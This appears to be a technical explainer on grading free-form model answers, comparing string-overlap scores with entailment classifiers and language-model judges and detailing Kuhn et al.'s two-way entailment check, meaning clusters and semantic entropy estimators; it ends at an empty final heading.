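# Grading Model Answers by Meaning: Semantic Entailment, the Two-Way Check and Language-Model Matching

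## Reference answers, string matching and where it fails

Answer grading is the step in a question-answering evaluation that decides whether a model's answer is right. The dataset usually provides a question and a reference answer, which it lists as correct (many papers call this the gold answer). The model answers the question in its own words, and a grader labels that answer correct or incorrect. A grader can be any procedure, from a string rule to a language model. The model's accuracy on the dataset is the share of its answers that the grader labels correct. Free-form answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers, which only require comparing two option letters, because people and models can word a right answer in many ways and a dataset lists only a few of them.

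For a long time, graders mostly compared strings. Two tests of meaning have since become common, both in response to particular failures of string matching. One checks whether two answers entail each other, meaning that a reader who accepted either as true would conclude that the other is too. The other uses a language model to judge, given the question, whether the answer matches the reference.

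### Four string rules

Two of the standard scores come from SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Every reference answer is a span of text copied from the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), who introduced the dataset, considered this a benefit because such answers are easier to grade than free-form ones. Their scoring ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and the usual implementation also ignores case. After this clean-up, exact match accepts an answer only if it equals one of the references.

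Token F1 treats both texts as bags of words and gives partial credit for the words they share. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). It also equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts, which is easier to work out by hand. If a question has several references, the highest score counts.

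Containment accepts any answer that includes the reference as a substring. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account, for grading summaries. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that list divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the answer. With equal weight on both, ROUGE-L is their harmonic mean. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5.

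Token F1 and ROUGE-L produce a number, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer counts as correct. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) compares the answer "WHO global leader" with the reference "World Health Organization global public health leader". The answer has three words, the reference has seven, and they share two, which makes F1 0.4. The answer is therefore correct at a threshold of 0.3 and wrong at 0.5, and the paper reports no consensus on which threshold to use. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which used mutual entailment to group a model's sampled answers, counted an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3, a threshold that Lin's sentence in which the gunman kills the police would pass.

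### Right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?", the reference is "Paris", and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". Exact match rejects the answer. Clean-up removes "the" and leaves five words, one of which is in the reference, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. Adding "not" before "Paris" makes the answer false, but precision falls only to 1/6 and F1 to 0.29. Containment accepts both versions. The table adds two more pairs and uses the same clean-up throughout.

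| Reference | Answer | Is it right? | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | yes | rejects | accepts | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Paris | The capital of France is not Paris | no | rejects | accepts | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| the early Polish state | Poland | yes | rejects | rejects | 0 | 0 |
| group A | group B | no | rejects | accepts | 0.67 | 0.67 |

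A threshold of 0.3 happens to sort the two Paris answers correctly, but the score doesn't detect negation. Any extra word lowers the score by the same amount. "The capital of France is surely Paris" also scores 0.29, so the threshold would wrongly reject it.

The Polish pair comes from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025), where the question is which other state ruled Silesia. The two phrases name the same state in the context of the passage, but they share no words, so F1 is zero. Saparina and Lapata therefore used a language model as judge. They kept token F1 as the training reward, finding it a good enough signal and much faster to compute.

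Li and colleagues use "group A" and "group B" to illustrate that shared words do not make two answers equivalent. The standard clean-up makes the problem worse by stripping the "A" as though it were an article. This leaves "group" as the reference, and "group B" contains that word.

A grader can therefore make false rejections, which mark right answers wrong, as with "Poland", or false acceptances, which mark wrong answers correct, as with "group B" or "not Paris". Exact match often makes false rejections but rarely makes false acceptances. Containment avoids some false rejections, but it accepts denials as well as hedges such as "Paris or Lyon". Raising the threshold on an overlap score reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. When Li and colleagues compared token F1 with their own judgments of 1,688 short answers, thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave 303, 51 and 100 disagreements,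 respectively. An evaluator without human labels cannot know which threshold gives the fewest disagreements, and the best threshold may differ for another dataset.

### What long answers did to the scores

String matching rejected correct answers from the start. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on SQuAD by scoring one person's answer against the other people's answers, and people reached only 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". These false rejections were tolerable while systems copied short spans out of a passage, but the problem became much worse with language models that answer in sentences.

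Token F1 is 2m/(m + n) when an answer of n words contains a reference of m words and the rest of the answer shares no words with it. For a one-word reference, a threshold of 0.3 passes answers of up to five words and fails every longer one. A correct forty-word reply scores 0.05. Containment still accepts a long answer if it includes the reference's own words, but a correct answer may not include them. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of a question asking whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were of the same nationality, with the reference "yes". Mistral-7B replied that each man was American and that both were of the same nationality. The word "yes" never appears, so all four string rules reject this correct answer.

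Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how much such rules understated accuracy. They drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 test questions of NQ-open, a benchmark of real search queries, and collected answers from twelve systems. Ten of the systems retrieved passages and took their answers from them. The other two were InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, prompted with only the question ("zero-shot") and with 64 example questions and answers as well ("few-shot"). This gave 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged every pair. They could use a search engine, but they didn't know which system had produced the answer or whether it was the reference itself. A third researcher settled the 202 cases where they disagreed.

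Zero-shot InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. Few-shot InstructGPT went from 33.9% to 75.8%, while the best system by exact match, a retrieval model called EMDR², went from 53.2% to 73.1%. The average gain across the twelve systems was about 24 points. Because the gains were uneven, the ranking changed, and few-shot InstructGPT moved from second-last place to first. With only 301 questions, the standard error on a score near 70% is around 2.6 points, so the exact order at the top deserves little weight, but zero-shot InstructGPT's 59-point gain is far too large to be sampling error.

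The two InstructGPT rows are perhaps the most informative. The two prompts scored 21 points apart under exact match but only 4 points apart under human grading. Most of the apparent gain in knowledge under exact match came from better imitation of the dataset's terse style, which the 64 examples had demonstrated. *SanSi* (2026) notes more generally that exact match and token F1 also measure an answer's form.

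Differences in wording explain only part of the accuracy that exact match missed. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people accepted but exact match rejected. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as the reference in other words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 20.6% answered questions with several right answers, of which the dataset listed only some, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Another 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references. A perfect test of sameness of meaning would recover the first group and some of the third, but it could not fix a wrong reference.

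The same study tried two existing alternatives to string matching. One was BEM, a small classifier trained on pairs of answers that people had labelled as equivalent or not. The other was a prompt that gave InstructGPT the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. The 493 false rejections fell to 217 with BEM, 149 with InstructGPT and 137 with GPT-4 using the same prompt. But these graders also accepted long answers with invented content. People rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, 47 of them because they found no support for what the answer stated. Of those 47, InstructGPT as grader accepted 30, BEM 18 and GPT-4 nine. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation.

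Language-model graders spread anyway, and the models behind them improved. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses one to decide whether "the FBI" matches the listed outcome "Federal Bureau of Investigation". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts its grader to label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. String rules are still in use, too. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) counts a SQuAD answer as right if it contains a reference answer or reaches a token F1 of 0.8. Checking for containment avoids penalizing long answers, but it would also accept "not Paris" when the reference is "Paris".

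### Where string rules still work

A string rule is sound when the evaluator controls the form of the answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) controls the form by extracting whatever follows the marker "Final answer:" in a model's reply, which leaves little need for a test of meaning. After clean-up, it accepts an exact match, a synonym from a prepared list (such as "true" for "yes"), or a number within 1% or 0.001 of the reference, whichever margin is larger.

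An exact match is also good evidence that a free-form answer is correct, though a mismatch is not good evidence that it is wrong. In *SanSi*, a language-model grader labelled as correct all 9,144 answers that exactly matched the reference. An evaluator can therefore accept exact matches without further checking and grade only the rest.

CuratedTREC, an older set of news questions, uses regular expressions instead of fixed strings as reference answers, which allows for variants of spelling and phrasing. On 444 of its questions, Kamalloo and colleagues found that pattern matching ranked seven systems in the same order as people did, except for the two InstructGPT versions, but understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. Someone also has to write the patterns, and they cover only the variants their writer thought of.

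When answers are written in a formal language, a computer can test directly whether they mean the same thing, which is better than comparing strings or asking a model. A computer algebra program can subtract one mathematical expression from another and check whether the difference simplifies to zero, which shows that (x − 1)(x + 1) and x² − 1 are the same answer. Queries and programs can be run and their results compared. In *Less Is More* (2026), a study of models that write queries for analysing source code, 26.7% of one model's queries matched the reference string on one task, while 43.3% returned the right result. Saparina and Lapata also compare database queries by what they return. These methods rely on a computer being able to work out what a formal expression means, and no such procedure exists for English.

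### Same words, same form, same meaning

Kuhn and colleagues separate three ways in which two sentences can be the same, and their examples suit the problem of grading well.

- Lexical sameness is sameness of words. "Paris is the capital of France" has it only with an identical copy, "Paris is the capital of France".
- Syntactic sameness is sameness of grammatical form. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France" share a structure and disagree about the fact.
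- Semantic sameness is sameness of meaning. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" have it, with a different structure and partly different words.

Lexical sameness implies the other two kinds, at least within one context, but neither of those implies any other kind. Exact match tests for lexical sameness, so its acceptances are reliable but its rejections are not. Overlap scores are a looser version of the same test, and they can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the first Paris sentence is the reference and the standard clean-up is applied. The Berlin sentence shares four of its five words with the reference and scores 0.8 on both token F1 and ROUGE-L. "France's capital is Paris" scores 0.67 on token F1, partly because clean-up turns "France's" into "frances", which doesn't match "france". It scores only 0.22 on ROUGE-L because the three words it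 shares with the reference are in the opposite order. At the 0.3 threshold, ROUGE-L accepts the Berlin sentence and rejects the paraphrase.

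## What it means for one answer to entail another

The two Paris sentences follow from each other, and neither follows from the Berlin sentence, so a test of entailment would sort them correctly. But "follows from" has a stricter sense in logic than in language technology, and the programs that test answers for entailment use the looser sense.

### Logical consequence and textual entailment

In logic, a conclusion follows from a premise if the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, contemporary accounts also require the link to be formal, which means it depends on the structure of the sentences and not on their subject matter. "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" entails "Paris is in France" because any sentence of the form "A and B" entails A. Many logicians would not count "Peter is Greg's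 cousin" as a logical consequence of "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son", because the step depends on what the family words mean.

Dagan, Glickman and Magnini needed a looser definition for a competition in which programs had to decide whether one short news text implied another. Their paper in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) says that a text T entails a hypothesis H if H's meaning can be inferred from T's, as people would typically interpret them. The definition assumes an ordinary command of the language and common background knowledge. Under a 2006 version, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used, T entails H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is ...".

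The two definitions give different results for a pair of sentences in *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018): "There are Algerians in Paris" and "There are Algerians in France". The first textually entails the second because readers know that Paris is in France, but the entailment isn't logical, since Paris could come to belong to another country. Graders need textual entailment, the looser relation, because nobody states the geography as an extra premise when answering a question.

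Textual entailment also does not require complete certainty. One text in the 2005 competition mentioned a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The PASCAL annotators marked the pair as entailment, even though he could in theory have been wounded and died the following year.

A text can also logically entail a claim without textually entailing it. The axioms of set theory logically entail that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorization into primes, but someone who asked whether this was true would not find out from a list of the axioms. Korman and colleagues point out that each step of a proof from the axioms may textually entail the next, so textual entailment is not transitive, since the axioms do not textually entail the theorem.

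They also criticize the 2006 wording. A reader of "John entered a million-ticket raffle" would infer that John most likely lost, but the text leaves the result open. Their own definition requires that a typical reader would be justified in inferring H itself, not only that H is probable. Whether a text meets this definition also depends on who the readers are. A chemist can infer "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" from "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green", but most other people cannot. For a chemistry dataset, the right reader is presumably a chemist.

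### Three labels and a direction

An entailment tester takes an ordered pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and usually gives the pair one of three labels. The label is entailment if a reader who accepted the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if the reader would conclude that it is false, and neutral if the reader would conclude neither. The table's examples use the question "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?", which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put to a language model in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

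| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It was launched on 1 October 1998 | It was launched in 1998 | entailment |
| It was launched in 1998 | It was launched on 1 October 1998 | neutral |
| It was launched on 1 October 1998 | It was launched in 1999 | contradiction |

The first two rows contain the same sentences in opposite orders. The exact date entails the year, but not the reverse, because a launch in that year could have happened on any of 364 other dates. In simple cases like this one, the more specific answer entails the more general one. Negation reverses the direction, so "It was not launched in 1998" entails "It was not launched on 1 October 1998", but not the other way round.

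Token F1 gives both orders the same score, so it cannot show the direction of entailment. *AMR4NLI* (Opitz, Wein and colleagues, 2023) compared one-way scores with symmetric ones, treating a premise as entailing a hypothesis when its meaning contains the hypothesis's meaning. One of the one-way scores was the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise, and its symmetric counterpart was essentially token F1. Each score was evaluated by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen entailed pair above a randomly chosen non-entailed one, given here as a percentage. Across four test sets with directional labels, the one-way score averaged 69.8 and the symmetric score 66.0. With a more elaborate measure based on graphs of sentence meaning, the one-way version led by 9.2 points.

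A wrong answer need not contradict the right one. If the question is which language someone speaks, "French" and "German" are neutral, because the person may speak both. "Paris" and "Rome" contradict each other as capitals of France only because readers assume that a country has one capital. The boundary between neutral and contradiction can also be unclear. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example of "The actor was helped by the judge" and "The actor helped the judge". Both could be true, which suggests neutral, but a reader might take the first to imply that the actor did not help. The paper merges neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment. A test of whether two answers mean the same thing can also merge them, since it depends only on whether each answer entails the other.

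### Why a bare answer needs its question

"Paris" on its own is only a name, so it is neither true nor false and entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it is short for "The capital of France is Paris" and entails that sentence. Kuhn and colleagues therefore require answers to have the same meaning in the context of the question.

The question can also change how two answers are related. "Paris" entails "France" when the question is where Édouard Manet was born, but not when it is which place has about two million inhabitants. In an extreme case, the reference answer to the question about Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood is just "yes". The model's reply that both men were American entails "yes" only when both are read with the question, because "yes" has no specific meaning without it.

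One remedy is to join the question to each answer and give the tester "What is the capital of France? Paris". This is easy to program and keeps the answer's wording. But the joined text is still not a statement, and classifiers learn mostly from pairs of statements.

The other remedy is to rewrite each question and answer as one declarative sentence. The PASCAL annotators did this by hand, for example turning "Who is Ariel Sharon?" into "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) automated it in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*. This is harder than it looks. To combine their example question "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with the answer "Trader Joe's", a program has to drop "does", change "go" to "goes", attach the answer to "goes" and not to "buy", and supply the preposition "to".

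Demszky and colleagues trained a neural model on examples written or corrected by crowd workers. Its sentences exactly matched a human version 45% to 57% of the time, depending on the dataset and ignoring case and punctuation. Exact match understates their quality, as it usually does. When people rated how completely the sentences preserved the question and answer, the model scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points below human writers, who averaged 4.8 out of 5. But some errors changed the meaning. For example, the model combined "When did Johnson crash into the wall?" and "halfway through the race" into a sentence saying that Johnson "shot into the wall".

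A more serious error is to leave the answer out of the statement. *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) reports that rewriting models struggled with long or complex questions and often made this error. The paper's fix was to append the answer whenever the statement contained fewer than half of the answer's words. Without such a check, two different answers could produce the same statement, and a tester would find that each entailed the other. Yes/no questions need their own rules, because a reply may add an explanation or offer an alternative. Mo et al. (2024), in *Controllable Decontextualization of Yes/No Question and Answers into Factual Statements*, sort replies to questions such as "Can you get snapchat on this phone?" by type, and each type needs a different form of statement.

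Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, compared the two remedies. They used a passage sentence as the premise and either the question joined to the answer or a rewritten statement as the hypothesis. They then ranked answers by confidence, using the classifier's entailment probability. Rewriting worked better on all five of their datasets. This result may not fully apply to comparing two answers, because joining then puts the question on both sides and makes the two texts more alike in form.

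Rewriting has also become easier, since a general language model can do it from a few examples. In *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, Yao and Barbosa (2024) had GPT-3.5 turn the answer "Oak Island" into "The TV show The Curse of Oak Island is filmed on Oak Island".

### Classifiers and prompted models

Kuhn and colleagues tested entailment with DeBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned on MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a dataset of sentence pairs that each have one of the three labels. Crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis to fit each label, so a classifier trained on these pairs learns what the workers treated as entailment. Kuhn and colleagues describe entailment as logical implication, but their classifier tests for textual entailment.

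To test whether "Paris" entails "It's Paris", the procedure is as follows.

1. Join the question to each answer, giving "What is the capital of France? Paris" and "What is the capital of France? It's Paris".
2. Put the two texts into one sequence, with a special separator token between them. The first text is the premise and the second the hypothesis.
3. Run the classifier, which computes a score z for each of the three labels.
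4. Convert the scores to probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of label i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the three labels.
5. Take the label with the highest probability.

If the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction were 3.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the probabilities would be 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the label would be entailment. Testing the other direction takes a second run with the texts swapped.

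An evaluator could instead accept entailment only when its probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5. This would seldom change the result for the four models that McCoy and colleagues tested, which almost always gave one label a probability above 0.5. The models gave one label a similarly high probability on pairs they got wrong, so a high probability is weak evidence that the label is right.

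Kuhn and colleagues tested their classifier on 300 pairs of short answers that they had labelled by hand as equivalent or not. It was right on 92.7% of pairs from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of pairs from CoQA, a set of conversations about passages. Chen and colleagues gave an MNLI-trained classifier a harder task, deciding whether a sentence from a passage supported an answer. The classifier scored 90.2% on held-out MNLI pairs. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, it accepted 82.5% of the reference answers and rejected 78.5% of the answers that a model had proposed for unanswerable questions. They concluded that classifiers trained only on standard entailment data were not effective verifiers on their own.

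A general language model can also be prompted to test entailment. Farquhar and colleagues tell the model that it is evaluating answers to a question, then give it the question and two possible answers. They ask whether the first answer semantically entails the second, and request one of the three labels in reply. A second call with the answers swapped tests the other direction. The question has its own line in the prompt, so the evaluator doesn't have to join it to the answers or rewrite them. The model replies with a word, however, so an evaluator who wants probabilities needs access to those the model assigns to its output.

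Farquhar and colleagues compared several entailment testers. For sentence-length answers they chose GPT-3.5 with this prompt, because it agreed well with human raters. For short factual claims taken from biographies they preferred DeBERTa, which gave better results on their training data. DeBERTa had slightly lower recall (it missed more of the true entailments), so they loosened their rule for when two claims mean the same thing.

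Yao and Barbosa also tried both kinds of tester in an entailment-based grader. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with DeBERTa for the entailment test and with Llama-2-7B for the rewriting, agreement with human verdicts fell by 4 to 6 percentage points on answers from each of five systems. Because they changed both steps at once, worse rewriting may explain some of the drop.

### Known weaknesses of entailment classifiers

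Classifiers trained on MNLI partly learn a shortcut, which is to predict entailment when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Such pairs are usually labeled entailment in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 in the training set that were entailments and 261 that were not. They then used templates to build a test set, HANS, in which the shortcut gives the right label only half the time. All four of their models did well on ordinary MNLI pairs, but on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong label, accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest of the four, always predicted that sentences like "The judge called the lawyer" entail their reversals, such as "The lawyer called the judge".

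In grading, this resembles the way token F1 fails on reordered words. An answer that swaps the winner and the loser of a match is wrong, even though it uses exactly the right words. Joining the question to both answers may make the problem worse, because the two texts will then always share many words.

DeBERTa is a later and stronger model than BERT, so the HANS figures probably overstate its errors. Such failures can also be reduced through training, as McCoy and colleagues did by adding HANS-like examples to the training data. But shortcuts still mattered in later tests by Opitz and colleagues, who used a BERT classifier trained on SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. Its AUC was 88.2 on the full SNLI test set but 76.2 on 3,261 examples chosen to be free of known spurious cues. The one-way word count, which needs no training, went from 70.6 to 71.0, so BERT's drop reflects its reliance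 on those cues more than any general difficulty of the examples.

Negation is another such cue. Demszky and colleagues list "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "none" as the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI. Of the 261 pairs that went against the overlap shortcut, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A classifier can get those pairs right by predicting contradiction whenever it meets that pattern, without working out what the negation applies to. It might then reject "in 1998, not 1997" as a match for "in 1998". These counts describe the training data, not how often a trained classifier makes this mistake. The cue seems to come from how people wrote the datasets. In pairs they made from movie questions, Demszky and colleagues found no negation words among those most typical of non-entailment.

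Numbers have the opposite problem of being rare in the training data. Demszky and colleagues examined 100 MNLI pairs by hand and found only four that required reasoning about quantities. Many reference answers are dates or amounts, so MNLI gives a classifier little training on a common kind of answer. The right label can also be debatable. If 30 people were killed in a train accident, it is strictly true that 27 people died. Korman and colleagues note that this still doesn't count as entailment under the guidelines for a later round of the PASCAL competition, presumably because readers take "27" to mean exactly 27. Grading needs the same label, since 27 is the wrong answer to how many people died.

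Some classifier errors reflect disagreement among people about the right label. In the 2006 round of the competition, two annotators gave the same label 89.2% of the time on average, and the organizers removed 18.2% of the test pairs because of disagreement. Demszky and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge how likely a hypothesis was given its premise, using 2,000 pairs made from right and wrong answers to questions about movies. Workers judged more than 90% of the hypotheses based on right answers to be more likely true than false, and about 80% of those based on wrong answers to be unlikely. But about half of the pairs in each group fitted neither strict entailment nor strict contradiction. A classifier has to give each of these pairs a single label, even though two careful people might well choose different ones.

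## The two-way check of Kuhn et al. (2023)

An entailment tester labels one ordered pair of texts. The two-way check of Kuhn and colleagues applies it in both directions and counts two answers as having the same meaning if and only if each entails the other, given the question. For the question "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "It's Paris" pass because a reader who accepted either would accept the other. The BSkyB answers "1 October 1998" and "1998" fail because the year does not entail the date.

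Kuhn et al. wanted to measure how uncertain a language model is about a question by sampling several answers and seeing how much they differ in meaning. A model that might write either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain only about the wording. Kuhn and colleagues therefore used the two-way check to compare a model's answers with each other. They graded correctness against the reference with ROUGE-L. Applying the two-way check to an answer and a reference came later.

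### An old definition with a new use

The definition of sameness as mutual entailment is much older than language models. Kuhn and colleagues trace it in linguistics to Culicover's *Paraphrase generation and information retrieval from stored text* (1968). In language technology, they cite Padó and colleagues, who used entailment features in 2009 to measure the quality of machine translations, and a 2010 survey of paraphrasing and entailment methods by Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis.

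Kuhn et al. (2023) believed they were the first to use mutual entailment to identify answers with the same meaning in question answering. They also contributed an algorithm that groups a set of answers by meaning, and semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty that they computed from the groups.

### Sorting answers into meaning clusters

A test on pairs does not automatically sort a set of answers into groups. "A means the same as B" has to be an equivalence relation, which is a relation with three properties:

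- It is reflexive, so every answer means the same as itself.
- It is symmetric, so if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A.
- It is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C.

Any relation with these properties divides a set into equivalence classes that do not overlap. Each member is equivalent to everything in its own class and nothing outside it. When the relation is sameness of meaning, each class contains every way of wording one particular answer.

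One-way entailment cannot sort answers into equivalence classes because it is not symmetric, as the example of the date and the year shows. Requiring entailment in both directions makes the relation symmetric. It may still not be transitive, because a classifier makes mistakes and sometimes accepts pairs that are only nearly equivalent. The resulting groups, called meaning clusters, therefore approximate the equivalence classes. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may depend on the order in which the algorithm compares the answers, though they saw no noticeable problem in practice.

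The algorithm works as follows.

1. Sample M answers to the question from the language model. M is usually ten.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster. Run the entailment classifier twice, once in each direction, with the question in front of both answers.
4. If both labels are entailment, add the answer to that cluster and return to step 3 with the next answer.
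5. If either label is neutral or contradiction, try the next cluster. If the answer matches none of them, open a new cluster for it.
6. Stop when every answer has a cluster.

Suppose the model gives "Paris", "Rome", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Rome", in that order. "Paris" starts the first cluster. "Rome" does not match it, so it starts a second. "It's Paris" matches "Paris" and joins the first cluster, so the algorithm never compares it with "Rome". "The capital is Rome" does not match "Paris" but does match "Rome", so it joins the second cluster. If the relation is transitive, the algorithm needs to compare a new answer with only one member of each cluster, which saves many comparisons.

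The pseudocode in the 2023 paper leaves out part of this. It has no instruction to stop after a match, and the line that opens a new cluster applies to every answer, even one that has already joined a cluster. Read literally, it would sort "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" into three clusters, with "It's Paris" in two of them. If the three answers had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the clusters would have a total probability of 1.4. The intended rule is clearly that an answer gets its own cluster only if it shares its meaning with no existing cluster. A comment marks the line as being for answers that are "semantically distinct", and Farquhar and colleagues, who include Kuhn and both coauthors, give this rule when they describe the algorithm in words.

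The clusters also depend on how the evaluator samples the answers. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). A higher temperature gives more varied but less accurate answers. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical and the two-way check became unreliable. They also tried multinomial beam search, which concentrates on likely sequences, but it produced less varied answers and predicted errors less well. In tests with up to 20 answers per question, sampling more than ten brought no significant improvement. Farquhar and colleagues also used ten answers, but sampled them at a temperature of 1 and found that the sampling details mattered little.

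In both studies, the researchers separately generated the answer whose correctness they wanted to predict, using settings that favour the most likely wording. Semantic entropy therefore gives the same score to every answer a model might give to a particular question.

### From clusters to semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For K possible outcomes, it ranges from zero, when one outcome is certain, to log K, when all are equally likely. Semantic entropy counts all wordings with the same meaning as one outcome, whereas ordinary entropy counts each wording separately.

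Let x be the question and s an answer. The model builds s one token at a time, and p(s | x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of a meaning c is the total probability of all the answers that express it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in c.

Semantic entropy is then

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over the meanings c.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of answers to the question about the capital of France. Both sets have the same probabilities, and the logarithms are natural.

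| Answers | Probabilities | Ordinary entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris; Rome; London | 0.5; 0.4; 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris; It's Paris; London | 0.5; 0.4; 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Ordinary entropy is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.4 log 0.4 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.94, in both rows. In the first row every answer has a different meaning, so semantic entropy is also 0.94. In the second row, "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one cluster with probability 0.9, so semantic entropy is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.33. Only semantic entropy reflects the model's fairly high confidence in its answer in the second row. Merging clusters cannot raise entropy, so semantic entropy never exceeds ordinary entropy.

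### Three estimators

The definition of semantic entropy sums over every possible answer, but a language model can word an answer in too many ways to include them all. Researchers therefore have to estimate semantic entropy from the few answers they sample. The 2023 and 2024 studies did this differently.

Kuhn and colleagues averaged the negative log-probabilities of the clusters they found:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σ log p(Cᵢ | x),

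where |C| is the number of clusters. They described this as an unbiased estimator. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, pointed out that it is not a proper estimator of semantic entropy. The average would be right if each cluster entered it as often as the model produces that meaning. Instead, each cluster enters once, however likely or unlikely it is.

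The error can be large. For the clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the 2023 estimator gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2, or 1.20, but the true value is 0.33. This happens because the unlikely answer "London" has as much weight as "Paris". The paper's worked example avoids this problem by applying the definition directly.

Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability, as the definition requires. They first divide each cluster's probability by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

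P(Cᵢ | x) = p(Cᵢ | x) / Σ p(Cⱼ | x), and SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ | x) log P(Cᵢ | x).

The division matters because they also adjust for length. A long answer has a low probability simply because it is a product of many token probabilities, so they replace the product with the geometric mean. The adjusted values can add up to more than 1. Suppose they are 0.8 for "Paris", 0.7 for "It's Paris" and 0.3 for "London". The Paris cluster then has a value of 1.5. Dividing by the total of 1.8 gives cluster probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, and a semantic entropy of 0.45. Farquhar and colleagues say that adjusting for length has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

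Their third estimator, discrete semantic entropy, only counts answers. It sets the probability of a cluster to its share of the M answers. If the model answers Paris nine times and London once, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is again 0.33. This estimator works with models that return text but no token probabilities, which at the time included GPT-4, and it performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

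### How well the check agreed with people

Kuhn and colleagues used 300 hand-labelled pairs of answers per dataset, generated by a 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of open language models. Accuracy was 92.7% on TriviaQA. For CoQA, the main text gives 95.5% and the appendix 95.3%. The appendix is probably correct, since 286 out of 300 is 95.3% and no whole number of pairs gives 95.5%. The difference is trivial because the sampling error is more than one percentage point.

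These figures show that the check usually works on short answers, but they do not separate its two kinds of error. A false match puts different answers into one cluster, which lowers the entropy and can hide uncertainty. A missed match splits one meaning across two clusters, which makes the model look less certain than it is. Two classifiers with the same accuracy could therefore differ in whether they make semantic entropy too low or too high.

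### Predicting which answers are wrong

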